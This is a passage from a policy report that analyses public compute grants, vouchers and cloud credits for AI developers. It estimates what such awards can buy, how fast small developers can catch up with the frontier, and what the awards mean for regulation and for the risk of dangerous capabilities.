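A much larger group of researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM in 2022. French research bodies granted them time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. They reserved 416 A100s for the project, 384 for training and 32 as spares.

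Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), who measured BLOOM's carbon footprint, reported that its final training run took 1.08 million GPU-hours over 118 days. Training the 176-billion-parameter model on 366 billion tokens used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 had used two years earlier and about 15% of what Google had just used for PaLM. BLOOM still did worse than GPT-3 in Stanford's HELM evaluation, which mostly tests English. Some loss in English was to be expected because BLOOM was trained on 46 human languages.

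The final training run used a little over a third of the BLOOM project's energy, and much of the rest went to smaller and abandoned models. The final run's share was larger than at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, but a grant for that run alone would still have left most of the work unfunded.

Apertus, a Swiss model developed by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, came out in September 2025. It was trained on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers published the weights and the means to rebuild the training data, and reported that the model rivalled other downloadable models on multilingual tests. Apertus used the most compute of these projects, with more than eight times the pre-training compute of Sarvam's larger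 model.

Researchers also still use the TPU Research Cloud to train models. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6.4 trillion tokens, finishing in October 2025. Training it took about 80 times as much compute as training GPT-J.

| Model | Released | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Largest known run at the time | Share of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
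| GPT-J | 2021 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 11,000 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | 5% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 270,000 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1.3% |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 860,000 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2% |

The compute used to train these models grew about 420-fold in the four years from GPT-J to Apertus, while the compute used in the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold. Grant recipients therefore fell further behind even though the grants became much larger. The last two percentages may exaggerate the gap, because Grok 4 was unusually large and Anthropic reached the frontier with less compute.

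The machines could have supported larger training runs. Alps has about 10,750 H100-generation GPUs and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly nine months if it ran nothing else, but few public institutions would want to shut out their other scientists for that long.

A newer American award comes closer to the yardstick. In August 2025, NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for science. The money would buy 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP if it were all spent on renting H100s, but it also has to pay for staff and research over several years, so no single run will be that large.

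### Waiting, time limits and help

NAIRR awards compute quickly for a public scheme. Applicants write at most three pages, reviewers meet about once a month, and successful teams hear within three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Canada's first voucher recipients waited more than nine months for the government to announce their awards, although ISED also had to check each firm's finances.

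One common reason applications are rejected, according to Michael and Middelkoop, is that the team fails to show it can work at the scale it requests. Researchers who have never had many chips can't easily show this. NAIRR addresses the problem with a small trial award, which it decides within two weeks and which lasts up to three months. Dahan and colleagues recommend it for people with limited access to other resources. A voucher scheme could copy this cheaply, and it would give officials some evidence before they committed larger sums.

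Full NAIRR projects must use their hours within 12 months, which is long enough for a paper or a single training run. A group that wants to train a model, learn from it and train a better one has to apply again, and may not get a second award or the same machine. EleutherAI had to find a new donor as its models grew, and trained its next model, GPT-NeoX, on 96 A100s from CoreWeave.

Some programmes grant applicants less computing time than they request. In 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's academic supercomputers, reduced requests for ordinary processors based on the project's score and the size of the request. It made these cuts even though it had more processors than applicants requested, but they were smaller than in earlier years. Applicants who scored below 2.1 out of 5 got no allocation but could still use spare computing time.

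Giving applicants part of the compute they request is a sensible way to share a machine among people who run many separate simulations, because someone with 60% of the hours can do 60% of the simulations. But a language model trained with 60% of the planned compute is a weaker model, so an agency that wants a large model should give a few teams everything they ask for and refuse the rest.

Free chips are also of limited use to people who don't know how to run them. NSF paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help research groups use NVIDIA's donated cloud (Smith, 2024, *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant*). The BLOOM team lost one or two GPUs to hardware failures in a typical week, and relied on engineers from Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Microsoft as well as the staff of the supercomputer it trained on.

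*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) gives some idea of what expertise is worth. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal's team found settings that would train the same model on four GPUs in 18 days. This would reduce the GPU-days needed from 192 to 72, a saving of more than 60%, which is larger than the discount from most vouchers. Not every project has so much waste to remove, but a few good engineers shared between many grant-holders could plausibly save chip time worth more than it costs to employ them.

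The same paper surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower, and 85% had no budget for cloud rental. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time. For them, NVIDIA's minimum NAIRR award of 32 GPUs for a month would be a large improvement, though it is negligible compared with the computing used to train a frontier model.

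An earlier and larger survey found less demand for computing. Musser and colleagues (2023), in *The Main Resource is the Human*, asked more than 400 AI researchers how they would spend extra money. About half would have hired people first, and only about a fifth would have bought computing. Academics were no more likely than people in industry to say that a lack of compute held them back. The researchers answered in 2022, before large language models took over much of the field, so they would probably give computing a higher priority now. Many academics also choose questions that suit the machines they have, so they may not report a shortage.

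Paperwork sometimes makes it hard for researchers to rent compute. CloudBank, which NSF set up in 2019 with a $5 million award, handles accounts and bills for researchers who use commercial clouds. Researchers request a cloud budget in an ordinary grant proposal, so the same reviewers judge the research and the budget. NSF then pays CloudBank instead of the university, so the university charges no overhead on that money. If the university's overhead rate is 55%, $100,000 of cloud rental would otherwise use up $155,000 of the grant. At that rate, the exemption saves 35%, slightly more than Shanghai's standard voucher, and requires no new money for compute.

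### Credits for start-ups

Cloud companies give credits to start-ups mainly to win customers. In 2025 Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits over two years. Amazon's ordinary start-up programme offered up to about $100,000 in credits, which usually expired after one or two years. In 2024 Amazon also chose 80 young AI companies to receive credits of up to $1 million each.

At the baseline price, $1 million in cloud credits buys about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as an average Canadian award. In practice it buys less, because the big clouds' list prices are often higher than a neocloud's. A start-up that receives credits from several companies also can't pool them for a single training run.

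Google's terms show how a credit leads to a purchase. The credits covered the whole bill in the first year, up to $250,000, but only 20% of it in the second, up to $100,000. To collect the full second-year credit, a start-up had to run up a bill of $500,000 and pay $400,000 of it. The first year's credits also expired when that year ended. At the baseline price, $250,000 would keep about ten H100s running for the year, but a firm that needed six months to prepare its data would have half as long to use the credits.

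By the time the credits run out, the firm's data and software are on the provider's systems and its engineers know the provider's tools. Switching takes staff time that a young company would rather spend on its product. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. Credits are only one possible reason, since many customers are satisfied with their provider or were never offered credits. Concern about credits locking customers in led France to pass a law in 2024 that limits them to one year and bans exclusivity conditions.

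A start-up can still gain much more than it loses. It gets free computing when it has the least money, and lock-in does no harm if the company fails or would have chosen the same provider anyway. A public voucher that firms can spend with any provider avoids lock-in, though one that pays a much higher rate for one class of provider loses part of that advantage.

### Credits as investment

The largest credits are part of investment deals. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships in total.

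Under these deals, the cloud company gets shares or a claim on the developer's revenue, and the developer commits to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The FTC's staff called this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $800 million of it renting the company's chips. The $800 million comes back to the company, leaving it $200 million out of pocket. If providing the chips costs half of what the company charges, it spends another $400 million, for a total of $600 million. In return, it gets $1 billion worth of shares and $800 million of extra sales to report to its shareholders.

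So the investor can afford to offer more compute than a bank or an ordinary shareholder would pay for. In a shortage, a compute deal is also better for the developer than cash, because its supplier now has a financial interest in serving it. A government voucher offers neither advantage. Such deals helped the two best-known independent frontier developers grow, though both were already attractive enough to be offered them.

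The FTC's staff also reported that, in return, the cloud companies got certain rights to be consulted or to control decisions, some exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The deals could make it costlier for a developer to change provider, and could leave less computing for developers without such a partner. The staff presented these as risks to watch, not as findings that anyone had broken the law.

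It is uncertain how tightly developers are locked in to their cloud providers. Anthropic now rents computing power from SpaceX as well as from its investors, so at least one developer has become large enough to choose among providers, though a start-up with $350,000 of credits is too small to do the same.

If a government pays half the cloud bill of a company whose investor is also its cloud provider, part of the public money goes to the investor. Shanghai prevents the simplest form of this by barring companies from claiming subsidies for rent paid to affiliated providers.

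### Two voucher lotteries

None of these programmes can show what its recipients would have done without help. For that, the best evidence comes from outside computing.

In 2004 the Dutch government offered small firms vouchers worth up to €7,500 to buy research from universities and other public institutes. More than 1,000 firms applied for 100 vouchers, so officials awarded them by lottery. Because the winners were chosen at random, any later difference between winners and losers was very probably due to the voucher. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) compared the two groups and found that, of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused.

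This is a very strong result for a subsidy, but the study measured whether firms commissioned research soon afterwards, which is what the voucher paid for. It provides much less evidence about whether the research helped them.

Britain's Creative Credits trial followed firms for longer. In 2009 and 2010 the innovation charity Nesta gave £4,000 each to 150 small firms in the Manchester area, also chosen at random, to spend on creative services such as design or video. Each firm added at least £1,000 of its own. Bakhshi and colleagues (2013) reported in *Creative Credits* that a credit raised the likelihood that a firm would start a project with a creative business it hadn't worked with before by at least 84%. After six months, winners also reported more innovation and faster sales growth than losers, but neither difference was statistically significant after 12 months. With so few firms, the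 trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit, but probably not a large one.

Compute vouchers are unlikely to match the high additionality found in both trials. Few of the Dutch firms would have bought university research without a voucher, so nearly every purchase was new. An AI company, however, has to rent chips to operate. If it would have spent $600,000 on its own and a 50% voucher leads it to spend $1 million in total, the government pays $500,000 for $400,000 of extra computing.

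The fading effect is more likely to carry over to compute vouchers, because a voucher pays for one project and the firm then returns to its own budget. The firm keeps any useful model it trained, but models go out of date quickly.

The method is the part that applies best to compute programmes. A programme with more good applicants than it can fund could choose among them by lottery and compare winners with losers a few years later, at little extra cost. Officials who don't want to leave everything to chance could fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for those in between. NSF already had part of what such a comparison needs in NAIRR's first round, when it had more approved projects than resources.

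A trial would need more firms than most compute schemes have helped. In the Dutch study, 100 winners were enough because the effect was very large. Researchers would need about 400 firms in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in, for example, the share of firms that release a model. Canada's fund had supported 89 firms by November 2026. NAIRR, with more than 800 projects, is one of the few programmes large enough for such a trial.

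## Whether small subsidies can still help a developer reach the frontier

Even the largest voucher, Shanghai's for industrial models, would cover only about 3% of the cost of a frontier run. A voucher could still help if it makes the recipient more likely to do a frontier run later. Suppose a firm wins $3 million of compute, roughly the most that Canada's fund will give. Training costs might later fall within the firm's budget. Its project might attract investors, or teach its engineers things they can use on a bigger cluster. The firm might also start from a model that someone else has trained, or combine its award with other firms' awards.

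### Waiting for training to become cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor g each year, a model that costs C today will cost C ÷ g^t after t years. A developer with a fixed budget B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B. The wait in years is:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts g at about 6. For a run that costs $190 million and a budget of $3 million, t is ln(63.3) ÷ ln(6), or 4.15 ÷ 1.79, which is about 2.3 years.

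| Budget | Wait if g = 4 | Wait if g = 6 | Wait if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.28 million (large Chinese voucher of 2024) | 4.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| $0.95 million (average Canadian award) | 3.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| $3 million | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| $28 million (Sarvam's allocation) | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Bigger awards shorten the wait less than one might expect. Sarvam's allocation cost nine times as much as the $3 million award, but at the central rate the wait is only 15 months shorter.

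The rate, g, is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To estimate what extra compute achieves alone, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each family. They attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. This estimate rests on only three families of four models each. Llama 2 implies a g of 4 and Llama 3.1 a g of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If g were 1, waiting would not help a developer with a fixed budget.

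They also assume that methods improve at the same rate for runs of every size, and point out that savings might come faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. In that case the formula is too optimistic for a $3 million run, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But they left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers, so a follower with access to such answers may catch up sooner.

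The Japanese company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 18 months after GPT-4 came out, and reported results competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tests. If GPT-4 took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula predicts a wait of 21 months, which is close. This is only a rough check, because it covers one language and relies on the company's own results.

Rising rents delay the follower less than one might expect. The estimate of g is in FLOP, not dollars, so it has to be adjusted downward for rising rents. A single 40% increase, like the one in H100 contracts after October 2025, adds about two months to the wait. If rents rose by 40% every year, g would fall from 6 to about 4.3 in dollar terms, and the wait would grow to 2.9 years.

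### A frontier that keeps moving

A much more serious problem is that the formula uses a fixed target. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better methods add about 0.3 units a year to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year because their developers have also used more compute.

By the same estimates, a $3 million run starts about 0.7 units behind a $190 million run that uses the same methods (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart). After 2.3 years, the smaller budget buys a model as good as the old frontier, but by then the frontier has advanced about 1.3 units. A developer that waits with a fixed budget will therefore train better models over time but fall further behind the frontier.

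To keep the gap from growing beyond 0.7 units, the developer would have to increase its training compute about 4.5-fold a year. If rental prices stayed constant, its spending on that compute would have to rise from $3 million to $13.5 million after one year, $61 million after two and about $270 million after three.

Training runs may not keep growing. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so at least one leading developer has advanced without making every run bigger. If progress comes from better methods instead, a small developer that knows those methods could keep up on a smaller budget. But the leaders have a strong incentive to keep their best methods secret, and a developer that has to rediscover them needs compute for its own experiments. Either way, a one-off award doesn't last long enough to keep a developer at the frontier.

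### Whether a small award attracts investors

A developer whose spending must grow 4.5-fold every year needs investors. The best evidence that a small grant can attract them comes from energy start-ups. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied firms that applied for the US Department of Energy's small-business research grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many a separate office would decide to fund. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

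*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the same study, found that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. The grant also raised the chance that a firm earned any revenue from 52% to 63%. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) matched the applicants to census records and found that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant.

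Larger follow-on grants, of up to $1 million, achieved much less. Howell's summary of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports no measurable effect except a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of the first-round winners never applied for the larger grant, and a disproportionate number of them had already found venture capital. The programme also barred firms from the larger grant if they had changed their business strategy, which good start-ups often do. Canada's compute fund has a similar weakness, because recipients cannot revise their proposals.

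Howell concludes that the grant money mattered because it paid for a prototype. The grants don't seem to have worked by signalling quality to investors, since the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed and a well-informed investor could learn very little from a win. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company developing wave power, won a grant in May 2011 to test its generator and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive credited the test results, not the prestige of the award. Santoleri and colleagues found much the same in a European programme for small firms, where grants improved the recipients' performance but firms that received only an official seal of quality did no better than before.

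If compute works the same way, a small award should help most when it arrives early and lets a firm build something it can show. The American grants were well suited to this because the department paid the first one as a lump sum, asked for no matching money and didn't monitor how firms used it. A compute voucher pays only for chips, and Canada's and Shanghai's mostly reimburse firms after they have paid the bill. Reimbursement is least useful to firms that are young and short of money, which are the firms that gained most from the American grants.

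A prototype also proves less in AI than it does for a device such as a generator, where it shows that the device works. A small language model shows that a team can train a small model, and an investor can already download better ones for free. An investor considering putting a billion dollars into a frontier developer needs to know whether its methods will still work with a hundred times the compute.

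Oscilla raised $1.6 million, far less than the $850 million to $2 billion of research compute that a developer with one frontier-scale run a year might need. Howell's result is about a firm's chance of getting any venture capital, and most firms that get some never raise nearly that much. Suppose a government made 1,000 awards of the average Canadian size, at a total cost of $950 million, and they had the same effect as the energy grants. About 90 more firms would find venture capital. If one in a hundred of those went on to raise billions, the programme would produce about one more frontier contender. That might be good value, but the one-in-a-hundred rate is invented and probably too high.

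Selection is harder to dismiss for AI developers than for Howell's energy firms. Her method measures the effect on firms near the cut-off, and a company that could raise billions is unlikely to be a borderline case. Sarvam is an example, though it received far more than a small award. It raised $234 million in June 2026, including $150 million from the IT services company HCLTech (IANS (2026), in *Sarvam AI turns unicorn after raising $234 million in Series B round*). Nvidia joined a $75 million extension in August (Kanchwala (2026), in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*). Two of the June investors, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners, already owned shares, and HCLTech wanted a partner to develop AI for its own customers. All three might have invested without the public award.

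However, Howell found that the grants' effect on venture capital was larger in cities that already had a lot of it, which suggests that investors overlook promising firms even nearby. In NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, she concludes that many one-off grants to small, young firms may do more for innovation than fewer, larger grants that follow the same firms for years. This is a good argument for a broad voucher scheme meant to encourage innovation in general, but a weaker one for a scheme meant to produce a frontier developer, because such a firm needs much more money soon after its first success.

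In the American air force's version of the programme, firms that won open competitions, where they could propose anything they thought the air force needed, were more likely to attract venture capital and to see the military adopt their technology, according to NBER. Those that won competitions on narrowly specified topics did no better afterwards. Canada's November 2026 call is broader than those narrow topics, but it is open only to health and life sciences projects, so it excludes a developer with a promising idea about training general models.

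### What a team learns from small runs

The $3 million award would pay for about 1.1 million H100-hours, enough to repeat the pre-training of Sarvam 105B twice. A team could use this compute to test data mixtures, compare model designs and find out which of its ideas fail. This is relevant practice because frontier developers also spend most of their research compute on experiments.

But engineers can learn some skills only on a large cluster. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a firm with 128 chips would have an interruption about once every 16 days. Its engineers could restart the job by hand each time and would never need the automatic recovery systems that a frontier run depends on. They would also learn little about linking tens of thousands of chips. Sarvam's engineers did learn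 some of this, because India gave them 4,096 chips at once. They would have learned less from the same number of GPU-hours spread over several years.

The engineers may also leave. A larger lab can offer higher pay and far more compute, and will want to hire the people who learned most from a subsidised project. The subsidy then helps train staff for the large labs it was meant to help smaller developers compete with. Higher pay may be a partial remedy. Firms that received the energy grants spent some of the money on their employees, raising average wages by about 11%, with the largest gains going to long-serving staff. A compute voucher can't be spent directly on pay, but if it covers a bill the firm would have paid anyway, it frees cash for salaries.

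Staff also move from large developers to new ones. Former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, the French developer, in April 2023, according to *Timeline of Mistral AI*. They had learned to train large models on their employers' chips. A few people with this experience may help a new developer more than a year of small experiments would, so a government might do better to attract them than to subsidise another hundred small runs.

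### Starting from an open-weight model

A developer that starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, benefits from someone else's training run. Suppose the original developer spent $30 million on the run and a subsidised firm adds $3 million of further training. If each dollar counted equally, the firm would effectively have a budget of $33 million, and the wait the formula gives for a model that costs $190 million today would fall from 2.3 years to about one year. That assumption is generous, because further training on a narrow subject can't make up for a weak base model.

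Adapting an existing model is probably the best use of a small award for most companies. It gives them a product they can sell, and the revenue may help pay for larger training runs. Sarvam, for example, adapted a French model before training its own.

A firm that improved an open model until it matched the best models of the day would have produced a frontier model, whoever paid for the first stage of training. With $3 million this is unlikely, because the best open models are already some months behind the best closed ones. The firm also depends on other developers continuing to release their weights, and it doesn't learn how to do the most expensive stage itself. Korea's science ministry decided that this mattered when it eliminated Naver for using a component with Alibaba's weights.

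### Combining awards into one run

Paying for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 average Canadian awards, or about 130 if each recipient added its own share of the cost. Without those contributions, all 89 awards made by November 2026 would together cover less than half the cost.

The subsidy rules make even a smaller joint training run difficult. Canada funds individual companies, each with its own compute contract and commercial plan. Shanghai requires recipients to use all the compute they rent for their own models, so a firm could not give its hours to a joint project. Even if the rules allowed pooling, separate rentals would not form a single cluster.

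Most recipients would also have little reason to join others in training a shared model. A company that detects wildfires and one that plans bus routes could use the same general-purpose base model, but they can download one for free. If they paid to train their own, they would have to agree on who controlled it, who could sell it and what happened when a member ran out of money. In the nearest precedent, BLOOM, hundreds of researchers worked on one model, but they had a single grant and a single public machine, and none of them needed to profit from it.

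A government that wanted a joint training run could ask groups of firms to apply together and reserve a cluster for the winners. This would be a large, concentrated award, and choosing the right team would be just as hard.

### Where five developers got their first compute

There is little evidence that any of today's stronger challengers received a small public award early on, as some should have if such awards often started developers on the way to the frontier.

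| Developer | Early private money | Public compute before its first large model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Money from the hedge fund High-Flyer | None known |
| Mistral | €105 million | Possibly time on an Italian supercomputer, amount unknown |
| MiniMax | Venture capital | None recorded as grant income in 2022 |
| Z.ai | Venture capital | Unknown |
| Sarvam | $41 million | 4,096 H100s for six months |

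Unusually, DeepSeek began with a large cluster and an owner that could afford to run it. The owner, High-Flyer, had assembled about 10,000 A100s, largely for its own research and trading, before it founded DeepSeek in 2023.

Mistral raised €105 million (about $113 million) in June 2023, two months after its founding and before it had released a model, so it could not have used a public award to impress those investors. The evidence on its first compute conflicts. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* quotes Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, as saying the company trained its models entirely on CoreWeave's machines. A comment in niko32's forum thread, *Which Mistral datacenter was used for training?*, cites Mistral's announcement of its first model as a sign that it used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Both could be right if they refer to different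 models or stages of the work. CoreWeave's page is marketing and the comment is tentative, so Mistral may have had some public help, but it also had €105 million of its own.

MiniMax comes closest to the path supporters of small subsidies have in mind, except that investors paid for it. In 2022 it spent $4.1 million on cloud services for training and completed two generations of language models. A Canadian award at the present maximum would have covered most of that cost. MiniMax then spent $47 million in 2023 and $141 million in 2024, a 34-fold increase in two years. Keeping pace with the frontier at 4.5-fold a year would have required a 20-fold increase over the same period.

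The developer had no revenue in 2022 and $3.5 million in 2023. It recorded no grants as income in 2022, and its unspecified other income in 2023 was $58,000. These figures don't entirely rule out public help, because accounting rules let a company subtract a grant from the expense it covers, and free machine time may not appear as income. But any public contribution was probably small compared with what investors put in.

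Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) began in 2019 with close ties to Tsinghua University, so public money had at least helped to train its founders. In 2022 it released a model with 130 billion parameters. Its whole research budget that year was 84 million yuan, or about $12 million, and by 2024 that budget had grown 26-fold. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that the company raised more than 8.36 billion yuan before listing in Hong Kong and then planned to raise another 15 billion in Shanghai. The Shanghai money alone would pay for eleven training runs of 10^26 FLOP. How much public compute Z.ai used in its early years is unknown.

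Only Sarvam clearly depended on public chips for its first large models, and of the five it is the furthest from the frontier. Its award was also about thirty times the average Canadian one, so its success or failure is weak evidence of what small subsidies can do.

This doesn't show that small awards are useless. Most voucher schemes began in 2024 or later, after four of these companies had already trained large models, and a firm that won its first voucher in 2025 has had little time to grow. MiniMax's early bills also show that a serious developer could once start with a few million dollars of compute, though that would be harder today because a new company's first model has to compete with much better free ones.

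### More developers above the legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An American export rule, since withdrawn, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU threshold and two exceeded the American one.

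*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute available for AI, estimates how much will go to training released models, and divides that among training runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. One company may account for several of these models. The number covered by the EU AI Act would be lower, since the Act doesn't cover models that are available only elsewhere, such as in China, but it could be higher if companies that modify existing models have to comply.

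Small subsidies add almost nothing directly to the forecast number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At baseline prices, a run of that size costs about $19 million, several times the largest voucher. If big national awards led to ten more such models by 2028, the median forecast would rise by about 6%. Regulators will have many more models to supervise mainly because private companies are spending more. Kumar and Manning point out that a threshold tied to the largest run to date would keep the workload steadier. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would bring in a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

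Small subsidies could matter more below the threshold. If g is 6, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach this year will take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year, which costs roughly $3 million. A firm with one good award could then train a model as capable as one that came under the European rules a year earlier, while staying well below the threshold. If the older model had dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, the newer one might have them too.

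People who worry about concentrated power see having more developers as protection. If two or three companies control the most capable systems, they can set prices, decide who gets access and put pressure on governments that depend on them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025), which announced the company's own cloud service, argued that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be limited to "two or three powerful companies". Mistral stood to gain customers from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Independent developers can also give outside researchers models to study and governments an alternative supplier.

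People who worry about dangerous capabilities see the same developers as additional sources of risk. A small company may have weaker security and fewer people to test its models. If it releases the weights, as several publicly supported developers have, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. More competitors may also pressure everyone to release models sooner.

Subsidies of a few million dollars are too small to create a rival to the leading companies, so they do little about concentration at the frontier. But they can increase the number of developers able to reproduce the abilities that frontier models had a year or two ago. That is mostly harmless if those abilities were harmless, or if people have had time to prepare for them, as software companies can by fixing the flaws that an earlier model found. It is more worrying for abilities that are hard to defend against,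 such as help with making biological weapons.

Governments have more influence over the training runs they pay for than over private ones. ISED and Shanghai already check what their recipients rent, and either could require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The paperwork would hardly be worthwhile for a $70,000 award, but governments could reasonably ask this of a firm that receives several million dollars to train a general-purpose model, and set aside part of the award to pay for the tests.
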